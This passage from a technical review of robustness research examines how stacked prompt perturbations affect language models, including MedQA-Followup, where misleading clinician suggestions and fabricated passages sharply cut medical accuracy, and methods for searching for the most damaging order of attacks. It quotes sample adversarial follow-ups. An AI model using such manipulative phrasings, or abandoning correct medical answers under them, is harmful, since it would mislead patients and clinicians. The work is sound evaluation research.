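The clearest sub-additive result came from LLaMA-3-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The model scored 69.2% on clean questions. Rewriting lowered this by 20.6 percentage points, the highest rate of typos by 19.1, and both together by 26.9. The table compares the combined loss with several predictions but omits the union, which requires results for individual questions.

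| Prediction | Loss in points |
|---|---|
| Worst single change | 20.6 |
| Sum | 39.7 |
| Independence | 34.0 |
| Independence, allowing for guessing | 30.8 |
| Observed | 26.9 |

Liu and colleagues call this saturation, meaning that after one change has lowered accuracy, the other lowers it little further. But part of the effect comes from the format of the exam. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so this model had only about 44 points to lose. Rewriting alone left it with 53% of that margin, and typos alone left it with 57%. If the two effects were independent, the stack would leave about 30% of the margin, which is an accuracy of 38.4% and a loss of 30.8 points. The observed loss is about 13 points smaller than the sum of the two separate losses, but only about 4 points smaller than the loss expected under independence.

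On the same exam, ChatGPT-5.2, a stronger model with more points to lose, lost about 15.3 points from rewriting, 4.9 from typos and 19.7 from both. The combined loss was close to the sum of the separate losses, about 20.2 points.

The results were less consistent on tasks with open-ended answers. On MT-Bench, where another model graded conversations, ChatGPT-5.2's combined loss averaged about 0.21 more than the sum of the separate losses, against a clean score of 4.40. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a response followed its instructions, the same model's combined loss was 8.4 percentage points less than the sum. So the same pair of changes can be super-additive on one task and sub-additive on another, even for a single model.

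DeepSeek-V3.2 was super-additive on both of these benchmarks. On IFEval, rewriting alone lowered its score by only 0.6 points, but adding typos produced an average loss 6.3 points greater than the sum of the two separate losses. This suggests that stacking causes new failures but doesn't prove it. Rewriting alone might break ten responses and repair ten others, leaving accuracy unchanged. If the stack breaks the same ten and repairs none, the number of correct responses falls by ten with no new failures. The result could also be due to chance, since Liu and colleagues sampled responses at a temperature of 1. Every combination is compared with the same clean score, so if that score was low by chance, they would all look more super-additive than they were.

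### Challenging a medical answer

*Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, by Manczak, Lin and colleagues, describes MedQA-Followup, which tests whether models keep correct medical answers when later messages challenge them. The first experiments, from October 2025, tested five models at a temperature of zero on 1,273 multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams.

The researchers gave misleading input either in the first prompt or after the model had answered. Some follow-ups attributed a wrong option to someone else, as in "A senior clinician believes the correct choice is" followed by a letter. Others supplied a passage of medical information. GPT-4.1 wrote the most harmful passages by picking the most plausible wrong option and then writing four to ten sentences that made that option look more relevant to the case. Neutral follow-ups only asked the model to check its work.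 The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | MedGemma 4B | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 91.2 | 92.5 | 90.5 | 64.2 | 84.7 |
| Wrong suggestion in the first prompt | 89.3 | 92.1 | 89.6 | 53.1 | 78.8 |
| Neutral follow-up | 84.6 | 92.0 | 89.9 | 64.1 | 84.4 |
| Wrong suggestion as a follow-up | 48.6 | 89.5 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 69.1 |
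| Misleading passage as a follow-up, worded as a search result | 13.5 | 47.8 | 32.5 | 24.4 | 27.6 |

The three middle rows are averages over several wordings. Wrong suggestions reduced Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 2.1% of its original value when they were in the first prompt and by 46.7% when they came after it had answered. The suggestions in the two positions had different wording, and some had no counterpart, so this gap does not establish that models are far easier to mislead once they have committed to an answer. For example, one follow-up included the phrase "An answer checker expects" with a particular wrong option, which cut Claude's accuracy to 31.7%, and no suggestion in the first prompt mentioned an answer checker.

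The closest match is probably between two suggestions that appeal to a recent similar case, one in the first prompt and the other in a follow-up. Claude scored 88.3% with the first and 34.0% with the second. MedGemma 4B scored slightly higher with the follow-up (58.5%, compared with 55.1%), so suggestions did not always do more harm after the model had answered.

Wording can have a large effect by itself. The researchers also presented the misleading passages as "additional context to consider" and asked whether they changed the answer. Claude scored 29.9% with this wording, compared with 13.5% when they wrote "I found this relevant information" and asked the model to reconsider. To isolate timing, an experimenter would have to put identical sentences in both positions.

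### New failures from a persona and a follow-up

The strongest evidence of new failures in MedQA-Followup comes from a comparison that the researchers did not present as a stack. They normally gave Claude and the GPT models a short persona, which described the model as an expert medical support agent and warned it about doctors' blind spots. They also ran the tests without the persona. These are Claude Sonnet 4's accuracies:

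| Follow-up | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| Identify and remove assumptions | 83.1% | 69.6% |
| Wrong suggestion from a senior clinician | 31.0% | 54.0% |

The persona alone made almost no difference. The request to remove assumptions caused a drop of 8.7 points on its own, but the two together caused a drop of 22.2 points.

Claude must have gotten some questions wrong only when both changes were made. It got 8.8% of the questions wrong with only the persona and 16.9% wrong with only the request. Even if those were entirely different questions, they would add up to 25.7%. With both changes, Claude got 30.4% wrong, so at least 4.7% of the questions, or about 60, were wrong with both changes but right with each one alone. The true number is probably higher, because the two groups almost certainly overlap.

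GPT-4.1 shows the same pattern with a passage arguing that the case left out information needed for a diagnosis. It got 7.5% of the questions wrong with only the persona, 14.9% with only the passage and 27.6% with both, so at least 5.2% of the questions failed only when the two were combined. Each figure comes from a single run, and the two comparisons are among the most extreme of many, so chance may have contributed. Still, about 60 such questions in each comparison is a lot to attribute to chance at a temperature of zero.

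The same persona raised Claude's accuracy by 23 points when the senior clinician made a wrong suggestion. A change that looks harmless by itself can make one follow-up much more harmful and another much less harmful, and testing the persona alone would have missed both effects.

### Stacking the follow-ups

The researchers also challenged the models more than once in the same conversation. Each stack began with a wrong suggestion from either a senior clinician or several colleagues, and another follow-up came next. Some stacks had three follow-ups: the clinician, then the colleagues, then a passage.

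The researchers used a union rule, which counts every question that a model got wrong after any of the follow-ups alone. They found that 85% of the combinations were sub-additive, meaning that they caused fewer errors than this count. In most of what the researchers call two-turn combinations, which contain three follow-ups, the models did better than after the most harmful of those follow-ups alone. Stacking consistently helped MedGemma 4B recover some of its losses. There were exceptions, such as the clinician's suggestion followed by the passage worded as a search result, which made most models worse.

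The 85% is partly due to how much the single follow-ups lowered accuracy. For Claude, the clinician's suggestion lowered accuracy by 37.2 points and the passage lowered it by 77.7. These drops sum to 114.9 points, which is more than Claude's starting accuracy of 91.2%. The passage alone made Claude wrong on 86.5% of the questions, and the union cannot exceed 100%, so a stack had almost no room to be super-additive.

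Random variation also makes a sub-additive result more likely, because the union includes chance failures from each follow-up's separate run. Suppose a model gets a question wrong in half of all runs, whatever the follow-up. The question has a 75% chance of failing in at least one of two separate runs, but only a 50% chance of failing in the single run where the follow-ups are stacked. Using a temperature of zero should have reduced this bias but not removed it.

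A sub-additive combination may still contain new failures, as in case 2 above. Up to 15% of the combinations were super-additive, and in each of those the model must have gotten some questions wrong after the stack that it got right after each follow-up alone.

One of the single follow-ups also comes close to stacking two changes in one message. It told the model that "senior and group opinions" favoured a wrong option and asked whether it agreed or would keep its answer. Its results can be compared with those of the separate clinician and colleague suggestions (accuracy in percent).

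| Model | Clinician alone | Colleagues alone | Both in one message | Sum rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.0 | 69.0 | 54.3 | 31.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.8 | 91.5 | 82.2 | 89.8 |
| MedGemma 4B | 32.9 | 63.6 | 58.1 | 32.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 75.3 | 83.2 | 69.6 | 73.8 |

For Claude, adding the colleagues made no difference. For MedGemma 4B, the combined message did far less harm than the clinician alone. The other three models lost more accuracy after the combined message than after the two separate messages added together. GPT-4.1 mini almost certainly failed some questions that it had answered correctly after each separate message. It got 11.2% of the questions wrong after the clinician's suggestion, 8.5% after the colleagues' and 17.8% after the combined message. If none of the combined message's failures were new, the clinician's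 and colleagues' failures could overlap on at most 1.9% of the questions. That is implausible, because the model got 9.5% wrong with no follow-up. However, the combined message was also worded differently, so the combination of authorities may not be the cause.

Manczak and colleagues later expanded the test to more than 15 models and filtered the questions for quality, leaving 1,050. The misleading passage was again the most harmful follow-up, lowering Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 93.9% to 25.5%. With two or more follow-ups, Gemini partly recovered, while Claude fell further, to 8.7%. If that figure is also for Sonnet 4.5, the stack did more harm than any single follow-up.

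These experiments provide little evidence about whether order matters. The original design appears to include one pair, the clinician and the colleagues, in both orders, but the researchers do not compare the two orders in their analysis. Every other combination has a fixed order. Because the model replies after each message, even a difference between those two orders could come from its earlier replies.

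### Why pairs of surface edits did more harm

Surface edits change how a prompt is written but not what it asks. In *Brittlebench*, some pairs of them lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%, far more than single edits did. This does not necessarily contradict the mostly sub-additive follow-ups in *MedQA-Followup*, because 45% is the largest drop among many pairs, while the 85% in *MedQA-Followup* describes most of its combinations. Romanou and colleagues also compared pairs with single edits and did not calculate the union. A pair can be worse than both of its members and still be sub-additive, like the stack that broke 25 questions.

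Surface edits also interfere with each other in ways that separate messages do not. The second edit acts on text that the first has already damaged, so it may make more changes than it would on the original. A follow-up message leaves the original question intact and available to the model.

The follow-ups in MedQA-Followup encourage the model to reconsider its answer. The message about the senior clinician includes the instruction "Review independently, then finalize", and most of the other suggestions contain similar instructions. A second follow-up therefore gives the model another chance to correct a mistake, which a second typo does not. This chance does not always help, as Claude's losses after the request to remove assumptions show.

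The follow-ups in a stack may also have supported different wrong answers. Each suggestion named a wrong option chosen at random, while each misleading passage supported the most plausible wrong option. If the researchers kept these settings when they stacked the follow-ups, the clinician's suggestion and the passage supported different wrong answers on about two-thirds of the four-option questions. A model that rejected one might have had more reason to reject the other.

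The difference in tasks probably matters too. Romanou and colleagues asked models for the letter of the answer, while MedQA-Followup told them to summarise the information and reason step by step. But reasoning may not protect a model much against surface edits. When Romanou and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its average loss from three kinds of word-level edit fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 percentage points.

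Model size is a less convincing explanation. Qwen3-8B's answers may be easy to disturb because it is small, but MedGemma 4B is about half its size and benefited most consistently from stacked follow-ups. Running both kinds of stack on the same model and questions, with the same judging rule, would show how much of the contrast comes from the changes themselves.

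## How to test for an effect of order

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether adding typos to exam questions and then splitting some of the words does the same harm as splitting the words first. Comparing accuracy under the two orders isn't enough, because the figures could differ by chance, or because one order produced more typos or made more of the questions unanswerable.

### Preparing the prompts

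Both orders have to start from the same questions, since separate samples might differ in difficulty. The researcher should save the text after each edit so that others can check whether the earlier edit is still present after the later one. Tran's library makes this easy because it applies one edit per call, and the user chains the calls. Some of its edits use a language model, whose output can vary, so a saved copy is the only reliable record of those edits.

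Some questions may come out identical in both orders. They don't belong in the main comparison, but they are worth running as a check. If the model scores consistently better on them in one order, something is wrong with the setup.

The two orders should also produce the same number of typos, which here may mean using a lower typo rate when splitting comes first. It makes sense to report the results with and without this adjustment. The unadjusted gap is the whole effect of changing the order, and the adjusted gap is the part that remains when the number of typos is equal.

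The next step is to check that each finished prompt still has the same correct answer. When Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check single edits, it agreed with human judges 94% of the time. But when nearly every edit is harmless, a judge that approves everything will also agree with people most of the time. Tran therefore deliberately included some edits that changed the content. The judge accepted 15% of those as preserving the meaning, compared with 67% of the ordinary edits.

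If either version of a question fails the check, the researcher should drop the question from both orders and report how many failures each order caused. Otherwise, an order that invalidates many questions could look harmless on the questions that remain.

### Running the prompts

The researcher then runs each order several times, sending the prompts in a random sequence so that changes in the service affect both orders equally. When the edits are random, some of the repeats should apply them again in the same order with fresh typos, because repeating one saved prompt measures the noise floor but misses the variation between one set of typos and another.

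Each run needs its own record of the question, the order of the edits, the seed, the finished prompt, the answer and the grade. To find failures that occur only when edits are stacked, the same records are needed for runs of the clean question and of each edit alone.

### A paired test on 500 questions

Here are invented results for 500 questions, each run once in each order:

| | Right in order two | Wrong in order two |
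|---|---|---|
| **Right in order one** | 310 | 60 |
| **Wrong in order one** | 40 | 90 |

Accuracy is 74% in order one and 70% in order two, so the order gap is 4 percentage points. The 400 questions with the same result in both orders say nothing about which order is better. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the other 100. If *b* questions are right only in order one and *c* only in order two, the statistic is

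$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0$$

If order made no difference, each of these 100 questions would be equally likely to favour either order. A statistic of 4.0 corresponds to a probability (*p*) of about 0.046 of getting a split at least this uneven by chance, just below the conventional limit of 0.05. But the formula is an approximation, and an exact calculation gives 0.057, which is above the limit. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points. This is weak evidence of an effect, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

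Pairing still helps a lot. Comparing 74% with 70% as though they came from two separate groups of 500 questions would give a *p*-value of about 0.16.

### How many disagreements order explains

Like the order gap, McNemar's test misses changes that cancel out. A split of 50 to 50 would give a statistic of zero, even if order had caused all 100 disagreements. So the researcher also needs to know how often the results disagree when the order stays the same.

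Suppose two runs of order one, with fresh typos each time, disagree on 80 questions. If order two is equally variable, we would expect the two orders to disagree on about 80 questions even if order had no effect. The 100 disagreements between them exceed that by only about 20.

The excess has a precise meaning. As before, let *s* and *u* be the probabilities of a correct answer to one question in the two orders. Two runs of order one disagree with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), and two runs of order two with probability 2*u*(1 − *u*). Subtracting the average of these from the probability that the two orders disagree gives

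$$s(1-u) + u(1-s) - \big[s(1-s) + u(1-u)\big] = (s-u)^2$$

The excess, summed over all the questions, estimates the total of these squared differences. A total of 20 could mean that 20 questions are always right in order one and always wrong in order two. It could also mean that the probability of a correct answer differs by 0.5 on 80 questions, with 60 favouring order one and 20 favouring order two. Both cases also produce a gap of 4 points. Running each question more times would distinguish them.

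The excess is uncertain too, because each count of disagreements would typically vary by six to nine questions if the researcher repeated the experiment. It also depends on how often runs of order two disagree with each other, so order two should have its own repeats. If two runs of order two disagreed on 100 questions, the average baseline would rise to 90 and the excess would fall to 10.

The McNemar test is still valid despite the 80 disagreements. Random variation within an order is equally likely to favour either side, so it makes the gap harder to detect but doesn't bias it. However, it can greatly inflate measures that count every change. Romanou and colleagues calculate a "brittleness score", the share of all variation in correctness that occurs within questions as the prompt changes. In this example, the score would be about 25%, but order would account for only about 5%. For this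 reason, they treat the prompt's share as an upper bound.

More runs reduce this random variation. With five runs of each order, the margin of error on the gap would shrink from about 3.9 points to 2.3. Even unlimited runs would leave a margin of about 1.7, because the effect of order differs between questions and the 500 questions are only a sample. The researcher needs more questions to get below that.

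### The cost of testing many orders

Twelve perturbations form 66 pairs, each with two orders to compare. If order never matters and the researcher tests each pair at the 5% level, about three comparisons will look significant by chance. The probability of at least one false positive is about 97% if the tests are independent.

A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the limit by the number of tests, here lowering it from 0.05 to about 0.0008. With 100 disagreements, a split would then have to be at least 67 to 33 to be significant under McNemar's test, so 60 to 40 would fall well short. The researcher can keep the limit higher by testing only a few pairs chosen in advance, for example those where one edit should erase the other.

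Testing every order is harder for longer stacks. Four perturbations have 24 possible orders, and ten have 3,628,800. Testing every order of ten on 500 questions would take about 1.8 billion runs.

Even if order had no effect, the best and worst of just 24 orders would differ by about 5 points on average, given the random variation in the example above. Someone who reports only that difference will nearly always appear to have found an effect.

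The solution is to choose the extreme orders on one set of questions and measure the gap on another. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly used a separate development set to choose good orders for the worked examples in a prompt. These orders performed almost as well as those chosen using the test answers.

### Covering every short sequence

When there are too many orders to test, software testers often look for a small set of orders, called a sequence covering array, that includes every short sequence of events. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) developed the idea in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* for a system in which people connected several devices to a laptop. Some devices might fail if others were not already connected, and each test required manual work.

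The events in a sequence don't have to be next to each other. For example, the order "a, d, b, c" contains the sequence "a, b, c". To cover both orders of every pair, two tests are enough, however many events there are: any list and its reverse. For four events, these six orders cover every possible order of every three:

- a, d, b, c
- b, a, c, d
- b, d, c, a
- c, a, b, d
- c, d, b, a
- d, a, c, b

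Suppose *a* adds typos, *b* paraphrases, *c* adds a persona and *d* adds padding. A failure that occurs only when the typos come before the persona and the persona comes before the paraphrase will appear in the last test, "d, a, c, b".

For ten events, 14 tests cover every three-event sequence and 72 cover every four-event sequence. Kuhn and colleagues build these test sets by generating many random orders, choosing the one that covers the most new sequences, adding its reverse, and repeating. In the laptop system, their tests found several errors that the order of just two events could not explain.

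They believed the idea was new, but *Excess Coverage Arrays and Levenshtein's Conjecture* (2024) traces it to Spencer's work in the 1970s. The paper also notes that covering every order of *t* events takes at least *t*! tests. The six-test example meets that minimum, so it contains each three-event sequence exactly once.

Testing so few orders is a weakness with language models. A device may fail every time someone connects it too early, but a model may fail on only some runs, so each order needs repeats. A failure in one order also doesn't show which of its sequences caused it.

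### Estimating the effect of each pair

Statisticians use order-of-addition designs to estimate how much order matters on average. The name comes from problems such as deciding when to add each chemical to a reaction. Peng, Mukerjee and Lin (2018), in *Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments*, build on a model that Van Nostrand proposed in 1995. For each pair of components *i* and *j*, let *z*ᵢⱼ be +1 if *i* comes before *j* and −1 if it comes after. The expected result is

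$$y = \beta_0 + \sum_{i<j} \beta_{ij} z_{ij}$$

Here β₀ is the average over all orders, and βᵢⱼ is the effect of the order of the pair. Suppose average accuracy is 70%, β is +2 percentage points for typos before the paraphrase and −1 for typos before the persona, and all other effects are zero. Adding typos, then paraphrasing, then adding the persona gives 70 + 2 − 1 = 71%. The best orders add the persona, then the typos, then the paraphrase, and reach 73%. The worst orders reverse that sequence and reach 67%.

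With four edits, the model has six pair effects and one average to estimate. Peng and colleagues' design needs 12 of the 24 orders:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d | a, c, b, d | a, d, b, c |
| b, a, d, c | c, a, d, b | d, a, c, b |
| d, c, a, b | d, b, a, c | c, b, a, d |
| c, d, b, a | b, d, c, a | b, c, d, a |

For any two edits *a* and *b*, *a* comes before *b* in exactly six of the 12 orders. The effects of the six pairs need to be fitted together to separate them. Comparing average accuracy between the six orders with *a* first and the other six would not isolate the effect of that pair, because when *a* comes before *b*, it tends to be early in the list and so is also more likely to come before a third edit, *c*. In eight of the 12 orders, *a* comes either before both *b* and *c* or after both. The proportion is the same in the full set of 24 orders, and the design preserves all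 such relationships between pairs. Peng and colleagues proved that, under this model, a set of orders with this property gives as much information per run as testing every order.

The savings are larger for longer stacks. Eight components have 40,320 possible orders, but Peng and colleagues found a design that uses only 168. *Exact optimality of augmented order-of-addition designs* (2026) proves that if a researcher adds one more order to a design of this kind, every choice is equally good by a standard measure of information.

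In some experiments, certain orders make no sense. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and designs for constrained order-of-addition experiments*, studied a six-question survey in which two questions had to come before the other four, and one of those four had to follow another because it referred to an image there. This left 24 of the 720 possible orders. They left pairs with a fixed order out of the model and found that the order of the remaining pairs had a significant effect on scores. A prompt experiment with an edit that must come last could likewise leave out every pair containing that edit.

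Adding up pair effects relies on a strong assumption. If a paraphrase repairs typos only when no persona has been added between them, the model will not capture this dependence. Peng and colleagues allow the effect of a pair to weaken as its members move further apart, but not to depend on what lies between them. A good way to check the assumption is to predict the accuracy for some untested orders and then test them.

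### Searching for the worst order with images

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, developed a way to search for the most damaging order of attacks on image classifiers. They combined changes to an image's hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, and sometimes added tiny changes to individual pixels. Each change had a limit, such as 10 degrees of rotation in either direction.

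The attack adjusts the strength of each change in small steps that increase the classifier's error. The order can be fixed in advance, shuffled at random, or optimised in what the researchers call a schedule. Optimising the order is difficult because it can't change by a tiny amount, as hue must come either before or after rotation.

Hsiung and colleagues get round this with a scheduling matrix, which temporarily lets every change occupy every position to some degree. Here is an invented example with three changes:

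| Position | Hue | Rotation | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Every row and column adds up to 1. The search then works as follows:

1. At the first position, apply each change separately to the image and blend the results using the weights in the first row (60% hue, 30% rotation and 10% contrast).
2. Do the same to the blended image at each later position. The final result is the surrogate image.
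3. Calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the classifier's error on the surrogate image, and adjust the weights to increase that error.
4. Rescale the matrix so that its rows and columns again add up to 1.
5. Convert the weights into an actual order by giving each position a different change. This matrix gives hue, contrast, rotation.
6. Attack the original image in that order, and repeat the search if the attack fails.

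The table shows the accuracy of four versions of one classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Training | No attack | Five changes, random order | Five, optimised | All six, random order | All six, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against pixel attacks | 87.0% | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
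| Against all six, random order | 82.3% | 69.9% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| Against all six, optimised order | 82.1% | 69.9% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |

Optimising the order of five changes lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy by a further 15.5 points. Optimising the order of all six made no difference to that classifier, because it was already wrong every time with a random order. The researchers ran ten experiments on the six-change attack with different starting points and found a significant difference between random and optimised orders.

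They also tested pairs in both orders on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Against a classifier trained to resist pixel attacks, changing the contrast first and the pixels second succeeded 58.2% of the time, compared with 48.8% in the reverse order. But the attack chose the strength of each change based on the result of the previous one, so reversing the order could also change the strengths. The 9.4-point difference shows the advantage to an attacker who can readjust the strengths, and may overstate the effect of order alone.

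The last two rows of the accuracy table show the researchers' defence, generalized adversarial training. It creates attacked images during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. It greatly improved accuracy under the combined attacks, but accuracy on unaltered images was about 5 points lower than with training against pixel attacks alone. Training with optimised orders took 28 hours instead of 16 and added 3 points of accuracy under the strongest attack.

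Later work broadened the search but made it less specific to order. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective Evolutionary Search of Variable-length Composite Semantic Perturbations*, allowed the same change to occur more than once. In one example on ImageNet, lengthening the sequence from three steps to five raised the attack's success rate from 23.8% to 35.5%, so the gain wasn't due to order alone. Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, considered 46 kinds of image change. They judged it virtually impossible to explore the possible orders and mostly applied the changes separately to copies of the image.

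### Searching for the worst order with text

Hsiung and colleagues' method doesn't transfer directly to prompts because it depends on blending. An image can be 60% one picture and 40% another, but no sentence is 60% "Whcih is a renewable resource?" and 40% a paraphrase of it. A researcher could blend the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model, but the result might not correspond to any text a person could type. The strength of many text edits also can't be varied smoothly, and researchers can't see the internal calculations of closed models, which they would need to adjust the weights.

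*Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (2023) describes the same obstacle for text edits in general. Its alternative is to define the allowed edits and their limits, choose a score to maximise, and search through the possible results. This approach would also work for order. With four edits, a researcher can test all 24 orders. With more, a researcher could use an evolutionary search like Sun and colleagues', which needs only the score for each order and so could work on a closed model.

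No one appears to have published a version of Hsiung and colleagues' optimised schedule for prompt edits, although the topic is narrow and such work could easily have gone unnoticed. In the closest studies, Li, Wang and colleagues looked for the best arrangement of examples, and Bugnot and colleagues tried every ordered pair of jailbreak rewrites but did not optimise longer sequences.

A search on text would also need a control for repeated attempts, because trying 24 orders gives the model 24 chances to fail. Running a single order 24 times would show how many failures to expect if order has no effect.
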